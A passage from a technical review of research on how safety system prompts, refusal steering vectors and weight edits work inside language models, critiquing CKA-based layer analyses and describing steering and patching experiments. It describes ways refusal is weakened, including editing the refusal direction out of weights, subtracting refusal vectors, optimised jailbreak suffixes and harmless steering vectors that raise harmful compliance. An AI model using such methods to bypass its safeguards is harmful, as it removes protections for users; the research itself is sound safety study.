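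So for these requests, making the model more willing to refuse worked, while improving its recognition of harm hardly helped. But the requests were blatantly harmful, so recognition had little room to improve. An instruction that forbids an unusual topic, such as a legal product that the chemicals supplier no longer sells, would have to both tell the model what to refuse and make it refuse. The plots also cover only the top layer, one step before the model chooses its first word. A shift towards refusal there shows that the model is about to refuse, but not where in the network the instruction took effect.

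### How far into the network does the instruction reach?

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) examined every layer of 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 20 system prompts, four in each of five categories, and 100 general queries that called for factual recall, reasoning, creative writing or following instructions. For each query, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar a layer's activations were with and without the system prompt.

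CKA compares the pattern of similarities among a set of items, not the items themselves. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it as a way to match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points. Here the items are tokens. Let X be a matrix with one row for each token's activation without the system prompt, and let Y hold the activations with it. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred matrices X̄ and Ȳ. Then

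CKA = ‖ȲᵀX̄‖² / (‖X̄ᵀX̄‖ · ‖ȲᵀȲ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the pattern is unchanged. As *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes, both matrices need the same number of samples. The comparison therefore has to leave out the instruction's own tokens, which have no counterpart in the run without it.

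Penetration depth is the share of layers at which CKA, averaged over the queries, falls below 0.95. If it falls below 0.95 at 8 of a model's 32 layers, the prompt's penetration depth is 25%. The table gives averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Category | Example | Mean penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | answer as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | answer only in bullet points | 44.5% |
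| Domain | answer as a cardiologist | 26.2% |
| Safety | refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

The safety and minimal prompts did not differ significantly. The gap between safety and persona prompts persisted in larger models, with 9.1% for safety prompts and 81.5% for persona prompts in Llama-3.1-70B, and 5.1% and 33.0% in Qwen-2.5-72B. Prompt length does not explain this gap, since the safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and the persona prompts 13.8. Personas further from a model's usual style tended to reach deeper, with 61.2% for the Shakespearean actor and 36.2% for the kindergarten teacher.

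One of the four "safety" prompts was permissive and told the model that it had no restrictions. Its layer-by-layer CKA profile had a mean correlation of 0.997 with that of the three restrictive prompts. Usama and Chang conclude that restrictive and permissive instructions use nearly identical computational pathways.

They also trained probes to identify a prompt's category from how it changed the activations. Mean accuracy was 97.8%, against 21% by chance, and it exceeded 85% at every layer. They interpret this as evidence that models encode a safety instruction throughout the network but hardly use it, so the instruction works as a late filter. They expect safety training to act mainly near the output, and suggest that this is why the instruction has such a narrow reach. They also suggest that this narrow reach explains why safety prompts are vulnerable to jailbreaks.

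If they are right, safety prompts and safety training share a shallow mechanism. The weight transplants by Zong and colleagues cast doubt on the premise that safety training is shallow, because the weights that carried refusal were spread through the network. The conclusion about prompts depends on what CKA measures.

### What CKA leaves out

Suppose a query has three tokens, with activations (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0) at some layer. The second coordinate is the component along the refusal direction, and the last token's activation determines whether the model refuses. The table shows what happens when a system prompt shifts these activations.

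| Shift | Last token afterwards | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) added to every token | (0, 3), towards refusal | 1 |
| (0, −3) added to every token | (0, −3), away from refusal | 1 |
| (0, 3) added to the last token only | (0, 3), towards refusal | 0.32 |
| (0, −3) added to the last token only | (0, −3), away from refusal | 0.32 |

In the first row, the activations become (1, 3), (−1, 3) and (0, 3). The column averages are 0 and 3, and subtracting them restores the original numbers. CKA is therefore 1, although every token has moved three units towards refusal. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, explains that the purpose of centring is to remove such "mean offsets".

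In the third row, centring gives (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (0, 2). The numerator is 4 and the denominator is 2 × √40, or about 12.6, so CKA is 0.32. Reversing the shift gives the same score. Two instructions with opposite effects can therefore have identical CKA profiles, whether or not the scores fall. A correlation of 0.997 shows that the restrictive and permissive prompts had similar relative effects from layer to layer, but not that they moved the activations in the same direction.

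Even a shift confined to one token may have little effect on CKA if the tokens differ greatly in other respects. If the first two activations are (10, 0) and (−10, 0), adding (0, 3) to the last token leaves CKA above 0.999. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) discusses earlier work in which removing low-variance components from a network's activations barely lowered CKA, even when it substantially reduced the accuracy of probes. A safety instruction that changes activations along one direction could therefore have a large effect on refusal and a very small one on CKA.

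The 0.95 threshold can also miss small changes. When Usama and Chang compared activations under identical prompts, CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. A layer that scores 0.96 is about 12 standard deviations below that average but still counts as unaffected. (They put the threshold about 300 standard deviations below the average, but their figures give about 16.) They also prove that, for small changes, the fall in CKA is at most proportional to the square of the change's size, so halving a change can cut its effect on the score to a quarter. The proof measures changes after centring, so it doesn't cover uniform shifts.

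Steering can be used to check the method, because adding the refusal direction to every token at one layer is known to cause refusals. CKA measured immediately after the addition would be exactly 1, however large the added vector. CKA might fall in later layers, which can transform each token differently, but it would not detect the intervention at the layer where the vector was added.

CKA also ignores rotations, so it stays at 1 if all the activations rotate together. Kornblith and colleagues had good reason to want this when comparing separately trained networks, which can represent the same information along different axes. But two prompts given to the same model pass through the same weights, which respond to particular directions. Rotating the activations away from those directions could completely change the output.

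A low CKA score can be misleading too. Davari and colleagues show that moving some of the points a long way, or even just one, can sharply reduce CKA while the same linear classifier still separates the points with equally wide margins. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two representations which compute the same function can have a CKA arbitrarily close to zero. The persona prompts' 50.3% therefore does not prove a deeper mechanism either, although it's plausible that answering in iambic pentameter requires extensive changes.

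### General queries gave the safety prompts little to do

A persona changes the answer to almost any question, but an instruction to refuse requests about violence should not change how a model answers a history question or writes a poem. On the 100 general queries, even a perfectly effective safety prompt might therefore look much like a minimal one. Lifting restrictions also hardly matters for questions that no restriction covers, so the permissive prompt had little to change. It would help to compare the restrictive profile with that of an unrelated short prompt. If their correlation were also near 0.997, the match would probably reflect the presence of any short instruction.

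Usama and Chang tested whether the layers with low CKA affect behaviour, but on coding rather than refusal. For ten requests to write Python code, they replaced activations at the five most affected layers with those from a run without the system prompt, then did the same at the five least affected layers. They measured the change in the share of output lines that looked like code. Patching the most affected layers had the larger effect in 16 of the 17 models. In the three largest models, the change exceeded 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the least affected layers. This is good evidence that the most affected layers help to control format, but the experiment did not test which layers carry a safety instruction's effect on a harmful request.

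Their other behavioural evidence has a similar gap. It doesn't show that a prompt with low penetration has little effect on refusal. Models with greater overall penetration depth gave more varied responses across the 20 prompts (rank correlation 0.761), but this result compares models, not prompts within a model, and it measures variety by textual overlap.

The probes may have scored well without finding anything that safety instructions have in common. They were evaluated by five-fold cross-validation on 1,900 samples (19 prompts, each combined with 100 queries), in which a probe trains on four-fifths of the data and predicts the rest. Usama and Chang report no test that held out whole prompts. If the folds mixed samples from every prompt, a probe could learn the trace left by each prompt's wording and memorise that prompt's category.

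A fairer test would train the probe on three of the four safety prompts and check whether it classified the fourth as a safety prompt. A control task that assigned the 19 prompts to categories at random would show whether the probe was only identifying individual prompts. Either test would be rough, because there are only four prompts per category and one of the safety prompts is permissive.

The probes show that the prompts leave detectable traces at every layer, including those where CKA barely changes. Their input is the difference between activations with and without the prompt, which preserves the uniform shift that CKA's centring removes. The apparent gap between encoding an instruction and acting on it may therefore be partly a difference between the two measurements. Consistent with this, CKA was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with the cosine similarity between the flattened activation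 matrices, which normally responds to a uniform shift. Usama and Chang treat cosine similarity as a negative control because it doesn't capture relations among tokens, but for a safety instruction the shift itself may matter more than those relations.

The two studies can therefore both be right. Zheng and colleagues compared the last token across queries at the top layer and found that safety prompts moved it in a similar direction for many queries. The other study compared tokens within each query at every layer. Its CKA would stay near 1 if all the tokens in a query shared this movement, or if the movement affected only a few tokens and was small compared with the ordinary differences between tokens. Neither study establishes which of these happens.

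Usama and Chang tested no attacks, so the explanation for jailbreaks needs separate evidence. Zheng and colleagues tested an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. Llama-2's official prompt reduced average compliance under this attack from 54.1% to 13.3% across the eight models. The strings came from attacks on Llama-2 Chat and were reused on the other models, so an attacker who optimised against the safety prompt itself would probably do better. Still, an instruction that barely changes CKA can greatly reduce a jailbreak's success.

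### How the instruction acts on the last token

In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests directly, using Gemma 3 1B and a one-sentence instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse dangerous requests. The instruction reduced the model's compliance with harmful test requests from 26.53% to 13.81%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 11.59% to 19.59%. Refusals of both kinds of request also rose in most of the older models.

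To describe its internal effect, they compared the activation that enters an MLP at the last query token with the instruction, A_safe, and without it, A_clean. They drew on a result that treats context as an implicit weight update and defined an operator

S = I + (A_safe − A_clean) A_cleanᵀ / ‖A_clean‖²

where I leaves a vector unchanged. Applying S to A_clean produces A_safe. The operator stretches activations along a single direction, by a factor

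λ = (A_safe · A_clean) / ‖A_clean‖² = (‖A_safe‖ / ‖A_clean‖) cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two activations. Dherin and colleagues treat λ as a dial for the instruction's influence, with values near 1 indicating little effect.

The single direction here follows from the algebra, because an operator of this form can turn any non-zero vector into any other. The operator also differs for each query and layer, so the result is not new evidence that all refusals depend on one shared direction.

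The activations with and without the instruction remained closely aligned, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, but that still allows a substantial shift. If λ is 1 and the cosine similarity is 0.9, the shift is about 48% as long as A_clean. Suppose that the instruction moves an activation from (10, 0) to (10, 3), with the second coordinate again pointing towards refusal. The cosine similarity is 0.96 and λ is exactly 1, so λ, like CKA, can miss a shift towards refusal. Dherin and colleagues themselves prove more generally that a shift at right angles to A_clean leaves λ at 1 without making S the identity.

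Their optimisation experiments test whether λ is useful for control. They adjusted the instruction to raise λ on harmful requests while keeping it near 1 on harmless ones, and varied the weight given to keeping it near 1. With a low weight, the model complied with fewer than 2% of harmful requests but refused more than half of the harmless ones. With a high weight, it behaved much as it did under the original instruction. At intermediate weights, the best version made from trainable vectors reduced harmful compliance by 3.86 percentage points and false refusals by 4.04. Prompting therefore does not have to shift the model towards refusal on every request, since an optimised prompt can make its responses to harmful and harmless requests differ more than ordinary wording does.

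This doesn't establish that λ carries the effect of an ordinary instruction, because optimising the prompt changes much else. Dherin and colleagues also tested the method of Zheng and colleagues, which targets the refusal direction, with an added weight on harmless requests. Its best version had 8.92% harmful compliance and 10.66% false refusals, compared with 9.95% and 15.55% for the best version based on λ. Promising candidates from the λ method were more reliable, with 10 of 11 still improving both rates on new requests, compared with 88 of 137 from the older method. The experiments covered only two sizes of Gemma, with 1 and 4 billion parameters.

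### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

The most informative requests would be harmful ones that a model answers without the safety instruction and refuses with it. There would be many such requests for Orca 2 and OpenChat 3.5, judging by their compliance rates. Researchers would run these requests and matched harmless ones under restrictive, permissive and unrelated system prompts of similar length.

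An experiment could measure how far each prompt moves the activations at each layer, and in which direction, without centring them. It could use the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal that *HARC* (2026) extracts, with requests that all end the same way to control for the last token. If the safety instruction improves the model's recognition of harmful requests, the activations for harmful and harmless requests should move apart along the harmfulness direction. If it only makes the model more likely to refuse, both should move along the refusal direction. A permissive prompt should move them the opposite way, even if its CKA profile is the same as the safety instruction's.

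Patching layer by layer would then show where the instruction takes effect. Inserting activations from the run with the instruction into the run without it is more informative than patching in the other direction, as Usama and Chang did. When the instruction is still in the text, attention heads in later layers can attend to it again and restore its effect, so a patch in a middle layer may fail even if that layer normally carries the signal.

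Patching experiments should score refusal itself. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) does this for individual neurons in models that process images and text. It measures how much a patch lowers a refusal score for the first token of the reply, averages the change over 250 harmful queries, and compares it with the effect of patching 300 control neurons. For a system prompt, the control could be activations from an unrelated prompt of equal length.

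If safety instructions work as late filters, inserted activations should cause refusals only when they come from the last few layers. If CKA has missed an earlier shift, activations from middle layers should also cause refusals, even where CKA is above 0.95. The researchers could then remove the refusal direction from the inserted activations and all later layers, and repeat the test. Any remaining refusals would suggest another route to refusal. Llama-2 may well have one, because its default prompt prevented most harmful answers even after Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of its weights.

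## How does a steering vector change behaviour?

Unlike a system prompt, a steering vector does not need attention to carry its effect from an instruction to the reply, but the two could still share a mechanism in later layers.

### Building and adding the vector

A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations with and without the target behaviour. For refusal, researchers compare harmful and harmless requests, but personality traits need a different comparison. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions in which one answer expressed a trait and the other its opposite. They ran each question twice, with a different answer letter at the end, and subtracted one run's activations at that letter from the other's. The rest of the text was identical, so its influence largely cancelled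 out.

When the software adds αv to the activations, a positive α promotes the behaviour and a negative α suppresses it.

The choice of layer matters because later layers have to turn the added vector into different words. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes adding a vector at layer 40, halfway through the network, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes adding one about two-thirds of the way through. Researchers often pick the vector from many candidates, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers choose by hand or with a statistical measure.

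Engineers also choose which tokens to modify. The first set-up adds the vector to every token, and the second adds it only to the last token of the prompt. A vector added to every token acts directly on each new word, whereas a vector added once can influence later words only through attention or through the words already written, as a prompt does.

The strength of the intervention depends on both α and the length of v. *From Behavior to Mechanism* scales its vector to length 1, while *Steering Awareness* keeps the original length. If the original length is 20, an α of 1 without scaling has the same effect as an α of 20 with scaling, so values of α from different studies are rarely comparable.

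### The two paths through attention

An attention head computes a query q_i for the current token and a key k_j for each token it can read. It then weights those tokens and combines what it reads from them:

a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

output_i = Σ_j a_ij h_j W_OV

Here d is the number of entries in a query, h_j is the activation of token j, and the softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The matrix W_OV converts what the head reads from a token into what it writes to the residual stream. The score path, or QK circuit, sets the weights and so determines which tokens the head reads from. The value path, or OV circuit, determines what information it takes from them.

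Suppose that software adds αv to every token. Leaving out rescaling, the head's output becomes

Σ_j a_ij (h_j + αv) W_OV = Σ_j a_ij h_j W_OV + αv W_OV

because the weights sum to 1. The head writes the extra term αvW_OV whichever tokens it reads from.

The scores respond differently. If steering shifts the query by s and every key by t, each score becomes

(q_i + s) · (k_j + t) = q_i · k_j + s · k_j + (q_i · t + s · t)

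before division by √d. The part in brackets is the same for every token j, and the softmax ignores anything that raises all the scores equally. Only s · k_j can redirect attention. (This calculation leaves out the position information that many models build into queries and keys.) A vector added to every token therefore always has a direct route through the values, but it redirects attention only if the shifted query matches some keys better than others. Which path matters more for refusal is a question for experiment.

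### Tracing refusal steering through a model

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied refusal steering in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added a refusal vector to make the models refuse 100 harmless requests, and subtracted it to make them answer 100 harmful ones.

Activation patching usually compares two prompts and looks at a single output token. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged and alters a whole reply, so Cheng and colleagues adapted the method. At each position in a steered reply, they gave the model the prompt and the reply so far, both with and without the vector. They measured how strongly the model favoured the token it would choose with steering over the one it would choose without it, skipping positions where the two tokens were the same.

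Next, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to that preference, because patching each of the largest model's 195,865 connections separately would have been very slow. They averaged the estimates over positions and replies, assembled the most important connections into a circuit, and cut off steering's influence everywhere else. Circuits containing 8–11% of the connections preserved at least 85% of steering's effect on the predictions, while the remaining connections preserved almost none.

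They also trained two other refusal vectors for Gemma and Llama. One made example replies with the desired behaviour more likely, and the other made those replies more likely relative to contrasting ones. The three types of vector pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet for any two of their circuits, roughly 90% or more of the smaller one was also in the larger. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice the size preserved less than 10%.

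In the toy model, three interventions shifted activations identically but relied on different heads. These refusal vectors show the opposite pattern, so a low cosine similarity between vectors does not rule out a shared mechanism. However, the vectors were all applied at the same layer, and the comparison didn't include a prompt or a fine-tuned model.

### Blocking each path

Cheng and colleagues tested whether steering works by redirecting attention. At every step of the reply, they ran each model without the vector and stored its attention weights, then reran the step with the vector but forced every head to use the stored weights. They blocked the value path in a similar way. In two further tests, they subtracted the vector only from the input to the heads' value computations, or only from the input to the MLPs. The table shows how many percentage points each change took off steering's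 success rate.

| What the researchers blocked | Average loss | Range across models and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 8.83 | 3–15 |
| All changes to attention values | 64.00 | 47–96 |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.00 | 17–86 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.17 | 23–76 |

Refusal steering therefore acts mainly through attention values and MLPs, and the vector itself rarely has to change which tokens the heads attend to. Attention may still change as a steered reply unfolds. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because the stored attention weights came from a model processing the same partly written reply, including any words that steering had already produced. If a reply began with an apology, for example, later tokens could still attend to it.

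The heads also make the vector easier to interpret. Cheng and colleagues compared the extra term each head writes, vW_OV, with the model's vocabulary. For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, this term matched words related to "forbidden" with all three vectors. One of the trained vectors had matched only unrelated words before the heads transformed it, so its connection to refusal became visible only after it passed through the model's existing weights. Another head counteracted the steering by removing concepts related to harm.

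Later layers seem to use only a small part of each vector. When the researchers set the entries that contributed least for their size to zero, steering kept most of its effect with about 85% of the entries removed in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen. In one Llama vector, keeping only 9 of 3,072 entries reduced the success rate on another set of harmful requests by only about 5%. The different types of vector shared more of their important entries than expected by chance. This may explain why vectors with low cosine similarity use the same circuit, since much of the difference between them lies in entries that have little effect on refusal.

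These results suggest that a refusal vector supplies a signal to the model's existing components, which turn it into a refusal. A system prompt may use many of the same components once attention has carried its effect to the reply. If so, the vector and the prompt should share some weaknesses but not others, as they did in the toy model.

### When steering does redirect attention

The result for refusal doesn't extend to every kind of steering. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied vectors added to the queries instead of the residual stream. Such a vector can act only by changing attention scores. When they removed the parts of the vector most likely to redirect attention, steering towards truthful answers largely stopped working. Redirection also harmed general performance by moving attention away from tokens the model needed for reasoning. Blocking only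 the harmful redirection kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the damage by a factor of five to seven.

A steering vector may also produce the right output without recreating the state that the model normally uses. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model perform a particular task. The tasks were changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen and translating English to Spanish in Llama.

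If steering recreates a natural state, inserting the model's own activation from a correct run should also work, but doing this at a single layer produced less than 2% of the gain from replacing activations at that layer and all later ones. The steering vectors produced 54% of that gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural change in activations. When scaled down to natural size, they had almost no effect. In Qwen, three other structured vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the one built for the task, so a vector's success there is weak evidence about how the model normally performs the task.

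Refusal vectors may be closer to natural activity. When tracing circuits, Cheng and colleagues used a strength of 1, which for the averaged vector shifts activity by the average gap between harmful and harmless requests. But they applied that shift to every token, although they measured the gap at a single position after the instruction. Even this milder steering therefore creates a pattern across the text that an ordinary harmful request may not produce.

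### How a prompt's effect varies from token to token

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured the equivalent pattern for prompts. They generated a reply with an instruction in the prompt, then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first shows how much the instruction changed them at each token.

For the personality traits studied, these shifts varied greatly in size from token to token. They were consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could take a different course, and often slight elsewhere. A fixed steering vector applied at the same strength to every token cannot reproduce this variation.

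The researchers therefore built a version whose strength depends on the current activation:

h + α · max(0, h · w + b) · v

Training sets v, w and b. If h · w + b is negative, the token receives no steering. One form of training makes the steered activations match the prompted ones. Another makes the prompted reply more likely without requiring the activations to match.

The next table compares several versions on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Another language model scored the strength of the trait, and the table gives the average score when the replies are as coherent as those produced by prompting. All the trained versions in the table learned to match the prompted activations.

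| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector, varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
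| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the vector's strength improved single-layer steering in all three models. Steering at every layer helped more, and a fixed strength then worked almost as well as a varying one. The model itself can apparently turn a uniform intervention into a more selective effect.

Measurements of the models' activations support this. Adding a fixed vector at one layer moved that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, but in later layers the steered activations were closer to the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. So a prompt and a steering vector can have different effects at first that become more alike in later layers. In a comparison using sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the steering method that best imitated the prompt varied its strength and acted at every layer. From layer 10 onwards, its activations were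 closer to the original prompt's than those from a reworded instruction were.

Imitation worked less well for formatting instructions. Four models followed 49–71% of them when steered with the version trained to match activations at every layer, compared with 62–86% when prompted. For several types of instruction, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute this to the method's restriction to one direction per layer (a rank-one intervention).

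The test was also unfair because five instruction types included details, such as the number of sections to write, that a single vector for "use sections" cannot express. Without those types, a version trained only to make the prompted replies more likely outperformed prompting in three of the four models. But it did not have to match the prompt's activations, so its success is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. None of these experiments tested an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

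### Harmless vectors that weaken refusal

If steering vectors pass through the same later components as refusal, a vector built for another purpose could interfere with refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors from harmless data, one to reduce unnecessary refusals and the other to make models reply in JSON, a structured data format. They gave the steered models 400 harmful requests without a jailbreak.

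The first vector raised the share of requests that Llama-3-8B answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5%. This is not very surprising, because the researchers built the vector by contrasting refusals with compliant replies. The JSON vector is a better test of shared mechanisms, since it has no obvious connection to safety. In Llama-2-7B, it raised the share of valid JSON replies on a separate test from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%.

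Xiong and colleagues give two possible causes. Steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of a reply, where refusals normally begin. JSON steering may make the model start with a bracket instead of a refusal, and the model then continues with an answer. The vectors also seemed to make the model's internal representations of harmful requests more like those of harmless ones. In a two-dimensional plot of activations, 58.2% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side of a boundary under JSON steering. The evidence for this second cause is weaker because the plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances. Prompting the model to reply in JSON, without steering, would help to show whether the format or the steering is responsible.

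Li and colleagues tested vectors for a wider range of traits in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were usually less than 15 points. A trait's meaning did not reliably predict the result. For example, steering towards sycophancy generally made the models less safe, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them safer.

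A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect on safety much better. For one type of jailbreak, the cosine similarity between the two explained at least 85% of the variation in this effect in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B.

The overlap causes less of the change in jailbreak success than this strong correlation suggests. When Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along the refusal direction, the average change shrank by only about 15–25% in the five larger models. They suggest that the vectors also affect other directions involved in refusal, or that later layers recreate the removed component. Either explanation fits the evidence that more than one direction controls refusal.

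### Removing the safety cost

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) searched for a better direction to remove from each steering vector than the known refusal direction. They wanted to restore refusals of harmful requests while preserving the trait and avoiding new refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged across three traits and seven settings, six of which used a jailbreak.

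| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The altered vectors had 88–113% of the original vectors' effect on the traits, depending on the model. They also worked against three types of jailbreak that the search had not used. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests hardly changed, but refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose by up to about 4 percentage points compared with the original vectors.

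Li and Kasneci conclude that a separable component of the vector causes the loss of safety. Their experiment shows that changing one component can prevent most of the damage, but that component did not necessarily cause it. Removing a direction can also make a vector promote refusal when it did not before. For example, suppose a vector is (2, 0), where the first number is the trait and the second is refusal. Removing its component along (1, −1)/√2 leaves (1, 1), which promotes refusal. Something similar may have happened in the two Qwen models, where jailbreaks succeeded less often with the altered vectors than with no steering at all. The search rewarded any increase in refusals of harmful requests, even beyond the model's normal level.

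The trait and its effect on refusal are also partly linked. For a power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B, removing two learned directions instead of one reduced jailbreak success slightly further, but cut the vector's effect on the trait by more than half.

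## Can a prompt, a steering vector and a weight change be rewritten as one another?

An intervention on activations is sometimes equivalent to a change to the weights, so one can replace the other without altering any output. A weight change can also reproduce a prompt's effect exactly, but in general each token needs a different weight change.

### Rewrites that hold for every input

Suppose that a matrix W turns an activation x into the output Wx, and an engineer wants to remove the part of that output along a direction r of length 1. That part is r(rᵀWx), and subtracting it leaves

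Wx − rrᵀWx = (I − rrᵀ)Wx

Replacing W with (I − rrᵀ)W therefore has the same effect, for every x, as removing the component along r from Wx each time the model runs. If the token vectors, attention modules and MLPs all write nothing along r, the residual stream never has a component in that direction. This is why Arditi and colleagues could edit the refusal direction out of a model's weights. The edit has to account for any rescaling of a module's output. Gemma, for example, multiplies each entry of the MLP's output by a separate learned factor, which could reintroduce a component along r.

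Adding a steering vector v to a module's output turns Wx + b into Wx + (b + v), which is the same as changing the bias from b to b + v. Gemma and Llama have no such bias in their MLPs, so an engineer would have to add one. The rewrite also requires adding the same vector at the same strength to every token, because a bias acts at every position. A vector added only to the last token of the prompt can't be rewritten as a bias.

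Someone who distributes a model could use this to build a refusal vector into the weights. The vector would then act in every conversation, as fine-tuning does, but it would still depend on the same later components as the original vector and share their weaknesses.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, point out that removing a direction can be written as adding a vector whose strength depends on the activation. If two activations have components of 5 and 1 along a unit direction r, removal adds −5r to the first and −r to the second, so adding the same fixed vector to both cannot reproduce it.

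### A prompt as a weight change

*The Safety Operator* took its algebra from an earlier result about prompts in general, which Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved for a broad class of networks. Let a be the vector that enters an MLP at some token without the prompt, and a + d the vector that enters it with the prompt. The MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix W. To get the same product without the prompt, W needs a change M such that

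(W + M)a = W(a + d)

which simplifies to Ma = Wd. As long as a isn't zero, one solution is

M = W d aᵀ / (aᵀa)

because multiplying M by a cancels the denominator. This change reads along a and writes along Wd, so it has the same form as the simplified weight change from safety fine-tuning, σ(v·a)u. Many other matrices satisfy the equation, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries, and it has no effect on activations at right angles to a.

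The prompt's shift also reaches the residual stream without passing through the MLP. Dherin and colleagues restore this part by adding d as a bias after the MLP, which they note is equivalent to adding a vector to the activations. In each layer, the rewritten prompt therefore consists of a weight change and a steering vector, both computed for one token. They tested the method on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the activations with and without the prompt agreed to about one part in a million.

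*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models without biases and tested it on Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars, written by a slightly annoyed robot. With altered weights and no prompt, the model produced the same tokens as the original model did with the prompt, and its output scores matched almost exactly. But the researchers calculated new weights for every token of the reply, and each time they first ran the original model with the prompt to record the activations to match. The method therefore cannot predict what the prompt will do next.

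The existence of an equivalent weight change also doesn't show where in the model the prompt acts. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would produce the same output, and that in theory a change to the final layer alone could reproduce the prompt's entire effect. That would be true even of a prompt that normally takes effect in the middle layers. The equivalence is therefore no evidence that prompting and fine-tuning share a mechanism.

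Evidence that prompting and training lead to similar changes would be more informative than the algebra. Dherin and colleagues gave a regression model a series of examples in its context, then separately fine-tuned its MLP weights on the same examples. Both methods reduced the error on new questions in similar ways, and the weight changes implied by the context closely aligned with those from fine-tuning. However, predicting numbers from examples is very different from obeying an instruction to refuse.

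### Why one weight change doesn't fit every token

Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and suppose that a prompt shifts every token's activation by (0, 1). Applying the formula to each of three tokens gives three weight changes, and the table shows how each change shifts all three tokens.

| Weight change calculated for | Shift to (1, 0) | Shift to (0, 1) | Shift to (1, 1) |
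|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

Each change is right for its own token but wrong for at least one other. No matrix can be right for all three. The third token is the sum of the first two, so any matrix that shifts each of those by (0, 1) must shift the third by (0, 2). A bias of (0, 1) shifts all three correctly.

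Now suppose the prompt shifts (1, 0) and (1, 1) by (0, 1) but leaves (0, 1) unchanged, as an instruction might if the first coordinate marked a forbidden topic. A bias can't reproduce this effect, but the matrix in the first row of the table can.

Real prompts are less tidy than either case. The token-to-token variation that Heyman and Vandeputte measured rules out a bias. A fixed matrix would work only if the shift happened to be a linear function of the activation, and the softmax in attention makes this unlikely. Without the softmax, a prompt would add

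Σ_j (k_j · q) v_j = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q

to a head's output, where k_j and v_j are the keys and values of the prompt's tokens and q is the current token's query. The bracket on the right is a matrix that depends only on the prompt. With the softmax, the prompt's tokens compete for attention with the rest of the text, so their contribution also depends on what else the conversation contains.

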